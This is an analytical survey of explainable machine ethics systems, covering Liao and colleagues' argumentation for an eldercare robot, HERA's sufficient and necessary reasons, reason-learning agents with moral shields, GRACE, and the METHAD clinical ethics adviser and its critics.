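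Ties produce more than one acceptable set. If notifying had scored −1 on autonomy instead of −2, its scores would be the same as warning's, and u5 would support each action against the other. One set would then support warning and another notifying. Liao and colleagues call an action sceptically justified if every acceptable set supports it, and credulously justified if only some do. The more cautious grounded standard would accept neither action. In such a tie, the robot can give a reason for rejecting the four lower actions but not for choosing between the top two.

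The same technique can settle conflicts among the robot's beliefs. In another example, the sensors report that the battery is both low and full. Under one rule, a low battery is not full. Under another, a full battery is not low, provided that it is working normally. The robot also has information that the battery is abnormal, so the second rule does not apply. "Low" therefore defeats "full", and the robot accepts that the battery is low and can explain why.

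Charging then scores 2 on readiness instead of 1, and warning still comes first. Liao and colleagues write that the comparisons between actions remain the same, but this does not match their own numbers. Seeking a task ranked above charging when the battery was full, and now the two are tied. Charging is three points better on readiness and two points worse on good, which exactly meets the minimums of u9, while seeking a task still beats charging by u4. The mistake does not change what the robot does, but anyone who asked about those two actions would get a wrong answer.

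### What the proof guarantees

Liao and colleagues prove that their representation of the ranking as arguments is sound and complete. Soundness means that any action the arguments justify comes first in some ordering that the principle allows. Completeness means that the arguments justify every action that can come first. If only one action can come first, every acceptable set of arguments supports it.

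The speech module in the care robot example offered no such guarantee. Like that module, the argument layer is separate from the sorting routine, so its reasons are post hoc, but it uses the same scores and clauses and must reach the same action.

The proof relies on two conditions that the paper does not state. One is that every action has an argument, but the layer builds arguments only for actions that satisfy some duty. Suppose that the robot can only charge, with the scores in the table, or wait, with a score of 0 on every duty. Waiting is one point better on both harm and good, so the principle ranks it first. But waiting gets no argument because it satisfies no duty, so charging becomes the justified action. Building an argument for every action would remove the problem and would make no difference in the medicine example.

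The proof also requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define such a relation, but u5 does not meet this requirement. For example, if three actions score 0, 1 and 2 on readiness and are otherwise identical, u5 counts the first as no worse than the second, and the second as no worse than the third, because it allows a one-point loss of readiness. No clause counts the first as no worse than the third. A sorting routine that compared only neighbours could therefore leave the first action at the top, even though the arguments would rule it out.

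Both problems can be fixed, and neither is a reason to give up the approach. But even a flawless proof would show only that two calculations agree. If the principle ranked the wrong action first, the arguments would support that action just as consistently.

### Two reasons for the same preference

Warning and notifying differ on one duty only. Warning violates the patient's autonomy to some degree, and notifying violates it to a high degree:

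warn − notify = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

u3 = (0, −3, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0)

u5 = (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Liao and colleagues cite u5 to justify preferring warning. A check of the difference against all ten clauses, which is not in their paper, shows that u3 also holds. The two clauses give very different explanations. Under u5, warning is no worse than notifying on six duties and at most one point worse on readiness. Under u3, warning is better because it respects the patient's autonomy more and is no worse on harm. A patient who wants to know why the robot did not go straight to the overseer needs the explanation from u3.

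The explanation from u5 is true and the derivation that uses it is valid, but the explanation omits the autonomy score that decided the ranking. Because u5 holds even between two actions with identical scores, it cannot show on its own why one ranks above the other. Warning ranks higher because its extra point of autonomy means that no clause supports notifying over warning. If an engineer changed warning's autonomy score to −2, the two actions would be tied.

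Either clause is enough to produce the preference, so the ranking alone does not show which one the robot used, and this makes it harder to say what a faithful reason would be. A program that checked the clauses in numerical order and stopped at the first one that held would find u3 and never reach u5. The proof does not settle the question because it covers which action the arguments justify, not which clause appears in them. A simple remedy would be to report every clause that holds and the duties on which the two actions differ.

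The choice of clause matters less for warning and charging, where u7 and u10 both hold. Both clauses concern harm, so the patient would hear much the same reason from either. The paper's ranking also wrongly lists u8 as a ground for preferring charging to engaging. That clause requires a one-point lead on honouring commitments, and the two actions are level on that duty. Readers can find such errors because the paper prints every score and every clause. An inspector with the same records from a working robot could audit its decisions in the same way.

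### Scores and clauses without reasons

The arguments start from the scores, but the layer does not explain the scores. The decision tree derives them from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. If the patient objects that calling the overseer is no more intrusive than threatening to call, the robot can only repeat that notifying scores −2 on autonomy and warning scores −1, a one-point difference that determines which action ranks first.

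Some of the scores look odd. Charging gets 1 point for readiness even though the battery is already full. Returning to the waiting position gets 1 point for doing good to a patient who has just refused medicine. The examples behind the tree may explain these scores, but the argument layer does not include those explanations. Its output is that the robot passed up a gain in readiness in order to prevent harm, which matches the calculation even though charging a full battery would not have made the robot more ready.

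The clauses raise a similar question. By u7, an action that is one point better on harm can beat another that is four points better on autonomy, the largest difference the scale allows. Many people would reject this for a patient of sound mind. It would help to know which cases led to the clause, especially because GenEth starts every minimum at its lowest possible value and raises it only when it has to exclude a counterexample. A minimum of −4 on autonomy may reflect the ethicists' considered view that preventing harm matters more, or it may equally mean that nobody gave GenEth a case in which a small reduction in harm required greatly restricting the patient's freedom.

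GenEth already keeps some of the necessary information. Its interface displays a graph that connects each case to the clause it satisfies, and Anderson and Anderson suggest using the cases to support a decision by analogy. They also present this idea in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, their account of the general approach. The argument layer does not use these links, and Liao and colleagues leave the relation between principle and cases to future work. McLaren's experiments with SIROCCO had already shown that such links are useful. For u7, an inspector would also need the counterexamples that raised its minimums, because the cases that satisfy a clause do not show how broadly the ethicists meant it to apply.

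Luo, Liao and Gabbay later extended the method by applying argumentation to whole plans, in which one step may promote a value and another may demote it. This suits a robot whose warning only makes sense as a step towards getting the patient to take the medicine. The system still needs a source for the claim that a step promotes or demotes a value. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) deals with something closer to the patient's question about a second reminder. A user asks why the machine did one thing rather than another and names an ethical principle, and a planner looks for a plan that does the other thing while satisfying the principle. The principles are ready-made, such as "do no harm", so there are no training cases to trace.

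Patients would also need the explanations in a different form. Liao and colleagues criticise the use of logical proofs to justify a system's decisions, because many people will never be able to follow them. Their own formal explanation of the warning is that its argument belongs to the only acceptable set of arguments, since nothing attacks the assumption it rests on. A logician can check that, but it will not mean much to a patient who has just refused medication. They add a plainer version, in which preventing harm overrides the violations of autonomy and of the duty to do good. But notifying prevents just as much harm and still came second, so this does not explain why warning came first.

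Liao and colleagues nevertheless expect users to be more likely to trust systems that can argue for their actions. Their paper did not test this on anyone, although other researchers have run experiments on how reasons affect trust. Liao and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Ye and Johnson, which found that justifications from expert systems, an earlier kind of advice program, changed users' attitudes more than other types of explanation did. But a change in attitude does not show that the trust is warranted. A carer may well trust the robot more after reading that it put the patient's safety before its own battery, without realising that the battery was full.

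## Robots whose moral principle supplies the reason

Liao and colleagues had to add an argument layer to the eldercare robot because it could rank its actions but not explain them. In two other systems, the formula that determines whether an action is permissible also supplies the reason, so the reason should be faithful to the decision by construction.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents one of these systems, a software library called HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents). HERA contains several moral principles, and its developers see advantages in this. More people may accept an action that several principles permit, and when the principles disagree, a robot can hesitate and ask a human.

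### A lie for Mr Smith's health

In one example, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. He is unmotivated, so the robot tells him it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, but Mr Smith starts exercising.

HERA needs this story as a causal agency model, which a person has to write. The model lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, and what the robot intends by each action. It also gives a number to each action and consequence for how good or bad it is. The causal chain in this case is:

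lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → health

The robot intends Mr Smith's health, which is worth 5, while ill health is worth −5. Lindner and colleagues offer two ways to represent what is wrong with lying, giving −1 either to the false belief or to the lie itself. Suppose the modeller considers both bad and gives −1 to each.

HERA can test this model against the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad effects. HERA's version permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

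1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences that the action causes are good on balance.

In HERA, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program checks this by switching off the supposed cause and recalculating the rest of the model. Without the false belief, Mr Smith has no motivation, does no exercise and stays unhealthy, so the false belief is a means to his health.

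The lie meets three of the conditions. The robot intends Mr Smith's health, it does not intend the false belief, and the values of the consequences add up to 4 (−1 + 5). But the lie fails condition 1 because it is bad in itself, and condition 4 because it uses a bad means, so HERA classifies it as impermissible. Lindner and colleagues also built IMMANUEL, a robot that explains such judgements with stored sentence patterns. It can tell someone that lying is not allowed because it would involve a bad means.

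### Sufficient and necessary reasons

*Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) presents a general method for finding reasons in the logical formula that expresses a moral principle. A sufficient reason, which logicians call a prime implicant, is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. A necessary reason, or prime implicate, is a minimal statement that must be true for the verdict to hold.

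To find the sufficient reasons, HERA lists every combination of facts that would produce the verdict. It discards impossible combinations, such as those in which an action is both good and bad, and removes from the rest any fact that makes no difference. It then keeps the combinations that are true in the actual situation. To find the necessary reasons, HERA applies the same procedure to the opposite verdict and negates the results.

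The lie shows how the two kinds of reason differ. Assume that the lie makes Mr Smith healthier, that his health is good, and that the robot intends it. The verdict then depends on three facts:

L: the lie is bad in itself

B: the false belief is bad

M: the false belief is the means to his health

The doctrine of double effect gives:

impermissible = L or (B and M)

One sufficient reason is L, and another is B and M together. B is not enough by itself, because the doctrine tolerates bad side effects. The same formula can also take this form:

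impermissible = (L or B) and (L or M)

Each bracket is a necessary reason for the verdict. The lie would be permissible if neither it nor the false belief were bad. It would also be permissible if it were neutral in itself and improved Mr Smith's health without relying on the false belief.

No single fact is necessary to make the lie impermissible. The robot can truthfully explain that the lie is impermissible because lying is bad in itself, but if an engineer then changed the lie's score to 0, the lie would still be impermissible. Lindner and Möllney call this overdetermination. In their example, pulling a lever kills two people, and either death alone would make this impermissible.

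Where possible, the robot reports a fact that is a necessary part of a sufficient reason, an idea adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Such reasons tend to be short and to the point. For instance, if the lie itself were the only bad thing, "because lying is bad" would be both sufficient and necessary for the verdict. The overdetermined version has no reason of this kind, so the robot has to give one of the other two types.

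The search can also be slow, because the number of combinations may grow exponentially. Lindner and Möllney report that explaining a verdict under double effect took several minutes on a desktop computer, even for a simple dilemma with one person on each of two railway tracks.

### The same lie under a utilitarian principle

HERA's utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has better total consequences. The consequences of the lie total 4, while not lying leaves Mr Smith unhealthy, which has a value of −5, so this principle permits the lie. The −1 for the lie itself does not count because the principle adds up only consequences.

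With only two options, the utilitarian formula is a single comparison. The reason is that lying has better consequences than not lying, and this is both sufficient and necessary. The false belief made the lie impermissible as a bad means, but here it is a small negative consequence. The robot's intentions are not part of the reason.

Both reasons are faithful to their formulas, but neither explains to Mr Smith why the robot should follow one principle rather than the other. Lindner and Möllney recognise part of this problem, noting that someone unfamiliar with the principle might ask why causing a death counts as a reason, but they leave open how the robot should answer. They also doubt that principles always supply the right kind of reason. Their example, from the philosopher Michael Stocker, is a visit to a friend in hospital. "I visit you because visiting is not bad" would satisfy a principle,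 but the friend would expect to hear that the visitor cares about them.

### Explaining a plan by comparing it with another

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* extends this method from single actions to plans. Its main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. A railway conductor uses a planning program that follows a do-no-harm principle, which forbids causing a bad outcome. The program recommends leaving the lever alone, and the conductor asks why it recommends this rather than pulling the lever.

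No plan that includes pulling the lever satisfies the principle, so the program drops the principle and finds a plan that includes pulling the lever. It then extracts the necessary reason for each verdict and presents the two reasons together. Leaving the lever alone is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, while pulling it is impermissible because it causes one.

The conductor is not satisfied and asks again under the utilitarian principle. Pulling the lever is now permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. But the program still uses the do-no-harm principle to justify leaving the lever alone, so its answer compares two plans under two different principles. The explanation shows the conductor what each principle implies, but he has to choose between them himself. In the example, he prefers the utilitarian result and pulls the lever.

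The researchers tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. (The group sizes they report add up to only 242.) Each participant read a robot's judgement on the trolley problem, based on one of three principles: deontology (which here forbids only actions that are bad in themselves), utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Three of the six groups received an explanation of one option only, and the other three received a contrastive explanation, which also covered the alternative.

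Participants then predicted the robot's judgement in a second dilemma, in which a man can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy stranger off a bridge into its path. They rated how likely the robot was to judge that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, or that neither is.

The predictions depended strongly on the principle behind the explanation (p < 0.0001). Two groups read the same verdict, that pulling the lever is permissible. One group was given the reason that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and the other that saving five lives is better than saving one. The second group thought the robot significantly more likely to approve of pushing the stranger. Since the verdict was the same, the difference must have come from the reason.

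This is good evidence that people can work out something about a robot's principle from one short explanation, but they also had to add a judgement of their own. The robot had told the deontology group that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, but had said nothing about pushing people. Participants seem to have assumed that the robot would treat pushing as bad, which in HERA depends on a number that somebody enters. Because no group saw a verdict without a reason, the study cannot show how much explanations improve predictions overall.

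The contrastive explanations had no significant advantage over the others. The two comparisons closest to significance had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07. The researchers suggest that people may draw the contrast themselves, or that the simpler explanations already contained enough information. They also caution that they tested only a few simple principles on one dilemma, and that a principle with several rules, such as double effect, might need an explanation of its own.

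### When the model is wrong

HERA's reasons are faithful to the formula and the model, but the model may misrepresent the situation, partly because of HERA's own conventions. In Lindner and Möllney's dilemma with one person on each track, leaving the lever alone is permissible under the do-no-harm principle because it does not cause anyone's death. But in HERA, refraining from action never causes anything. The explanation does not mention this convention, though someone who believes that letting a person die can be as bad as killing them would object to it.

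The definition of cause can also produce strange reasons. In another of Lindner and colleagues' dilemmas, an overloaded boat with four people on board is about to sink. Throwing the biggest man into the sea would save the other three. He would drown in either case, so by HERA's definition throwing him overboard does not cause his death, and the do-no-harm principle would permit it for that reason. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but consider them irrelevant to the paper's purposes.

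A modeller can also make mistakes without noticing. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that runs on Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. When there is a fire at night, the house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. The model gives a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, because they use electricity. People can leave only if they can see. The developers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but the principle of double effect ruled this out because the lights being on was both a bad consequence and the means of getting people to safety.

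This case has the same structure as the lie to Mr Smith, where a consequence worth −1 was the means to one worth 5. Condition 4 ignores the size of the consequences, so a slightly higher electricity bill can rule out saving any number of lives. Many people would find the condition absurd in the case of the lights, even if they found it sensible in the case of the lie.

Some researchers argue that such a system needs no further checks if the people it affects approve its values in advance. Dennis and Fisher disagree, because many people could have read this model and missed the problem. The developers could not agree on a solution, but they now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on. This would take it out of the causal chain that leads to safety and reverse the verdict, although nothing in the house would have changed.

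A faithful reason would at least have made this mistake easy to find. If the house had said that it must not turn on the lights because they are a bad means of saving the residents, anyone reading this would have known that the model needed correcting. But it is hard to get someone to ask for the reason before there is a fire. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking specific scenarios in advance, such as whether the house always evacuates the residents in a fire, by day or by night.

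### An agent that learns reasons from a judge

HERA's principles stay the same until a programmer changes them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that learns its moral reasons from corrections. The agent uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties which actions to take. A separate component, the moral shield, removes any action that conflicts with the agent's moral reasons. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions based on its training.

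The agent in the example operates in a grid world with a northern and a southern shore, joined by a narrow bridge. Its job is to take a parcel from north to south as fast as possible. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, that person falls in too.

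Suppose the agent has learned two rules. It should wait if someone is on the bridge, and it should rescue anyone who is drowning. The rules follow a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which a higher-ranked rule can override a lower one without deleting it. The agent has not yet learned which rule ranks higher.

One person is drowning, and another is blocking the bridge that is the only way to reach the first. The agent works out that it cannot follow both the rule to rescue and the rule to wait, because rescuing requires stepping onto the bridge and waiting forbids it. It has no ranking of the rules, so it picks one at random. If it picks waiting, the shield removes stepping onto the bridge from its options, and the agent might stand idle while the person drowns.

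A moral judge, which may be a human or a program, then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. If the agent had no rule about drowning people, it would add one. Here it already has the rule, so it only ranks rescuing above waiting, and it goes to the rescue the next time.

Before the correction, the agent could have explained that it waited because someone was on the bridge. That reason is partly faithful, since the rule about the bridge did remove the forward step. But it does not explain why the agent waited rather than attempting a rescue, or why it stood idle when it could have moved left or right. A faithful explanation would have to mention the random choice for the first and the rewards used in training for the second.

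After the correction, the agent can give a real reason for putting the rescue first, though not everyone will find it a good one. To reach the drowning person, the agent has to knock the other person off the bridge. Baum and colleagues find the ranking intuitively convincing. The ranking applies no matter how many people are on the bridge or how unlikely the rescue is to succeed.

Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the agent's reasons support it, and externally justified if the reasons that really apply support it. The shield can guarantee only internal justification. External justification depends on whether the judge has taught the agent good reasons and whether the agent has the facts right. In the proposal, the agent receives the morally relevant facts as labels and knows in advance which steps count as part of a rescue. Dennis and Fisher found in a 2018 survey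 that most earlier ethical reasoning programs similarly received the facts ready-made or used very simple methods to establish them.

The learning rule can also produce rankings that no judge intended. After a correction, the agent ranks the judge's reason above every rule it was following at the time. Suppose it was waiting at the bridge and staying close to a small child by the water, and the judge tells it that it should have moved aside for a wheelchair. It could have done so and still stayed near the child, but it now ranks making way above both rules. Later, it might leave a child in danger to let a wheelchair pass and accurately report that making way ranked higher, even though nobody had ever compared making way with keeping a child safe.

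### From the bridge to a therapy assistant

Baum and colleagues left the evaluation of their proposal to later work. Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A shield can enforce the duty not to push people off the bridge, but rescuing someone takes a series of steps, so the agent trains a neural network for that duty. In initial tests, the agent learned its reasons from corrections and acted on them.

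The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the results show that the agent can learn rules somebody has already written down. Human judges would sometimes contradict each other or themselves, a problem Baum and colleagues had also left for later. Dargasz writes that an agent that pushes one person off the bridge to save another is arguably reasoning soundly, but also discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a possible weakness.

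Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the idea to almost any AI system, including large language models. Their design, GRACE, has three parts. A moral module uses ranked reasons to determine which types of action are permissible. The AI system then chooses a specific action, and a guard blocks it unless its type is permitted. A moral advisor, who may be a user or a committee of experts, corrects the moral module when something goes wrong.

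A hypothetical therapy assistant illustrates the design. It has two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the assistant protects it and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk because harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.

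The next message is the same, except that the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about reporting now conflicts with the rule about the patient's wishes, and the advisor has never ranked the two. GRACE permits either action and lets the AI system choose, perhaps by how serious the risk is or how likely an intervention is to succeed. If the system decides to call for help, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

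The moral module can accurately report that both actions were permissible and give the reasons for each. But the language model chose between them, so the module cannot explain why the assistant called for help or kept quiet, which is what the patient's family would want to know. The advisor could later rank the two rules to settle similar cases in future, but the explanation for this decision would remain inside the language model.

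Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the moral module's reasons can only be as good as the advice it receives. They report early prototypes for reinforcement learning and for language models. They are working on a full version, and plan to test whether it can learn from real human overseers and how good its justifications are.

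## A clinical ethics adviser that answers with a number

GRACE can give reasons for the actions it permits but may leave the final choice to a language model. METHAD, a program designed to advise hospital staff on moral dilemmas, by contrast always arrives at a recommendation but gives no reasons in words. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), a team of ethicists and engineers from the Technical University of Munich, present it as a proof of concept in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*.

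A user describes a patient and a proposed treatment, and METHAD returns a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). The program applies the same textbook principles as the Andersons' MedEthEx but is meant to cover many types of dilemma, including abortion, consent in minors, advance directives and futile treatment.

The user, who may be a doctor working with the patient, answers up to 20 questions. The questions on beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's welfare, cover how much the treatment might add to the length and quality of life, and how likely that is. Those on non-maleficence, the duty not to harm, cover possible losses and the patient's willingness to risk them. A slider records whether the patient would rather live longer or live better. The questions on autonomy cover the patient's age, their capacity to decide, any advance directive,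 and how well a relative or other surrogate knows their wishes.

METHAD leaves out the textbook's fourth principle, justice. Meier and colleagues argue that there is no agreed theory of how to distribute health care fairly, and they didn't want to build any particular theory into a pilot study. Users have to consider separately whether a treatment might cost too much.

### From twenty answers to one score

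METHAD's model is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes with fixed meanings joined by weighted connections. It has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, others for principles, and one for the recommendation. One node raises another if the weight between them is positive, as capacity to consent raises autonomy, and lowers it if the weight is negative, as a loss of quality of life lowers non-maleficence.

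The program updates the map in rounds. Each node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, after multiplying each value by the weight of its connection. An S-shaped function then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Meier and colleagues describe this rule in words. In symbols, with the most common S-shaped function, it is:

A_i(t+1) = f( sum over j of w_ji × A_j(t) )

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

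A_i(t) is the value of node i in round t, and w_ji is the weight of the connection from node j to node i. The rounds continue until the values settle.

An invented map with three nodes shows the arithmetic. One input is the expected benefit of an operation, here 0.8. The other is the strength of the patient's refusal, which is 1 because the patient is fully capable of deciding. The third node is the recommendation. The benefit has a weight of 2 and the refusal a weight of −3.5:

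score = f(2 × 0.8 − 3.5 × 1) = f(−1.9) = 0.13

The map's output is a recommendation against operating. A second round gives the same result because the inputs haven't changed. METHAD needs more rounds because values also pass through intermediate nodes. In one of its published examples, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. The score first rises sharply because the benefit is enormous and the risk small, then falls as the refusal takes effect. This order depends on how the nodes are connected and doesn't show which consideration matters more, though it may look like a doctor having second thoughts.

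### Training on 69 cases

The team wanted the map to learn its weights from decided cases, so they took 69 cases from published casebooks. Carson Strong, the ethicist whose procedure had inspired Truth-Teller, had co-written one of the books. The team rejected court rulings because what is legal is not always ethical, and opinion surveys because they cannot capture enough detail about a patient. They gave each case a label, which was the recommendation METHAD should learn to make. The casebook often suggested one, and where it did not, the institute's own ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend.

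A genetic algorithm then searched for weights. It starts with random sets of weights and picks those whose scores come closest to the labels. It combines these into a new generation, makes occasional random changes, and repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving.

To test METHAD on unseen cases, the team trained it on two thirds of the dataset and held back the rest. They did this with three different splits and trained ten maps on each, because the algorithm's random element can produce different weights every time. Counting scores of 0.5 or more as approval, METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of unseen ones. The results for unseen cases varied widely by type:

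| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Requests for futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 75% |

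Three mental health cases are too few to show anything, and none of the categories is large. The overall figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often the ethicists favoured treatment, because a program that always recommended treatment would agree with them whenever they favoured it. Meier and colleagues say METHAD would need hundreds more cases.

Agreement is a crude measure as well. A METHAD score of 0.45 against an ethicists' label of 0.6 counts as a mistake, while a score of 0.55 against a label of 1 counts as correct, although the score is barely in favour and the ethicists are certain. The average gap between score and label on unseen cases was 0.23.

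### Patients who say no

At first, METHAD's scores were badly wrong for competent patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who turns down a blood transfusion. Most ethicists agree that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die, but METHAD's scores for treating these patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high.

In many of the training cases, the treatment offered a large benefit with little risk, and the recommendation was to treat. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, adds that patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy and benefit nearly always supported the same recommendation. The algorithm had too few cases where the two conflicted to learn that autonomy prevails when they do.

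The invented map can reproduce the mistake. If the weight of the refusal were −1 instead of −3.5, the score would be f(1.6 − 1) = 0.65, and the map would recommend operating on a patient who had refused. Benefit would outweigh refusal whenever it was above 0.5, whereas with a weight of −3.5 it never can, because benefit cannot exceed 1. A set of cases in which patients almost always agree to beneficial treatment gives the algorithm little evidence for choosing one weight over the other.

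The team corrected METHAD by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. They used the same method throughout, changing one value in a case while keeping the others constant, so that the algorithm could learn which factors make a difference. In the published results, refusal of treatment has the highest agreement of any type.

The developers could make this correction because they already knew the right answer. If METHAD made a similar mistake in a case where ethicists are less sure what to recommend, such as that of a teenager with anorexia, it might go unnoticed.

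### Readable weights but no argument

Meier and colleagues chose a fuzzy cognitive map partly because people can inspect it. In a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, individual nodes usually have no meaning a person could recognise. In METHAD, an ethicist can look up how strongly decisional capacity affects autonomy, and can object if the weight seems too low. Logical rules like those the Andersons used are even clearer, but Meier and colleagues think such rules work badly with vague information and would become long and convoluted in medical ethics.

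A doctor who sees only 0.13 does not benefit from any of this. Besides the competent patient who refuses treatment, the published examples include a patient with limited capacity who requests a treatment that probably won't prolong her life and would make it worse. METHAD advises against giving it. If both cases scored 0.13, the doctor would have to accept the first patient's refusal and turn down the second patient's request. She would need to tell them very different things, and the number wouldn't help her with either conversation.

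METHAD can also plot how the principles influence the score in a particular case. A doctor who could read the plot would know more, but she would still have to turn it into an argument herself. In the invented map, the refusal contributed −3.5 and the benefit 1.6, so a program would need only a fixed sentence pattern to report that the patient's refusal outweighed the expected benefit. That reason would be faithful, like the ones IMMANUEL gives, because it would come from the numbers that determined the score.

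Citing a trained weight would not justify the recommendation. If the patient's family asked why refusal counts for so much, the answer would be that this weight helped to match the labels. Other weights might have matched them about as well, since 69 cases and their variations may not be enough to determine the weights of 54 connections. An ethicist who inspects one trained map might approve of a weight that would be different after another training run.

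This difference between a readable model and a stated reason explains why commentators disagree about METHAD's transparency. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, expect it to make decisions more transparent, because people are often unsure what their moral intuitions are based on, and a committee that disagreed with METHAD's weights would have to spell out its own. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, object that programs that automate ethics consultations would in effect be black boxes, and that staff who relied on them could not explain or justify treatment decisions to patients. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues have in mind a committee that can see the weights and has time to discuss them, while Byrnes and Robinson's objection fits a nurse on a night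 shift who has only the score.

### Objections and replies

METHAD was a pilot study, but it attracted a lot of criticism. The project's website, *METHAD*, lists commentaries by 26 individuals or groups. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, point out that many of the inputs are subjective, so different users could get different recommendations for the same patient. In the invented map, a doctor who considered the patient only marginally capable might enter 0.4 for the refusal instead of 1. The score would rise from 0.13 to 0.55, and the map would then recommend operating. METHAD's test results don't show how large this problem is, because the test did not compare the answers of different users.

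Coin and Dubljević also find a bias towards treatment, which they attribute partly to the scale's lack of a neutral midpoint. This explanation is less convincing, because scores of exactly 0.5, which count as approval, must be rare, and 0.45 counts as rejection just as 0.55 counts as approval. Their other explanation is that METHAD assesses outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, while neglecting duties such as fairness. The assessment of harms should work against treatment, but assessing outcomes twice could still let them outweigh autonomy, as they did when METHAD recommended treating patients who had refused.

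In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) mainly criticize the omission of justice. They consider any such algorithm unethical if it ignores justice, because social and economic conditions affect who receives care in the first place. They do not oppose automation in general, and they work on software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data. Their criticism is strong when an intensive care unit has one free bed, because advice about each patient separately cannot settle who gets it. But leaving justice out openly may be better than hiding a disputed theory of it in the weights, provided users remember it is missing.

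Rahimzadeh and colleagues also warn that people may rely too much on automated advice. They mention anchoring, the tendency to base a judgement on the first piece of evidence available, however weak. A doctor who saw a score of 0.13 before thinking about the case could be influenced in this way. Aurelia Sauerbrei, Nina Hallowell and Angeliki Kerasidou make a more basic complaint. They call METHAD a classic example of "technical sweetness", meaning that the team built it without enough thought about what good it might do and never explained why AI was the right way to help.

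Meier and colleagues replied in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they separate criticism of how they developed METHAD from the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. They had already addressed some of the objections in their original article, where they wrote that hospitals could add or remove nodes to suit local laws and customs, and should use METHAD only where they consider its principles appropriate. They did not intend it to operate unsupervised in the foreseeable future, and wanted people to be able to override its advice or appeal against it. They suggested using it to train students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance in minor cases. These users would probably need reasons even more than a committee would.

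### Can a doctor answer for advice she cannot examine?

Supervision requires a human in the loop who can take responsibility for the decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the human often cannot do so without being able to learn the system's reasons. Their example is a personnel manager whose software ranks job applicants, but the argument also applies to doctors.

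Baum and colleagues start with fully automated decisions. If one wrongs someone, the system's developers may have had no way of foreseeing it, and so many people may have been involved that nobody can fairly take the blame. Baum and colleagues want somebody to be responsible, because the prospect of blame makes people more careful and because a victim should be able to demand an apology or amends. Having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee this, because people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, including its moral significance. Suppose Herbert rejects a Black woman on the advice of accredited software that, unknown to him, is biased against Black women. He knows that he is rejecting her but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating.

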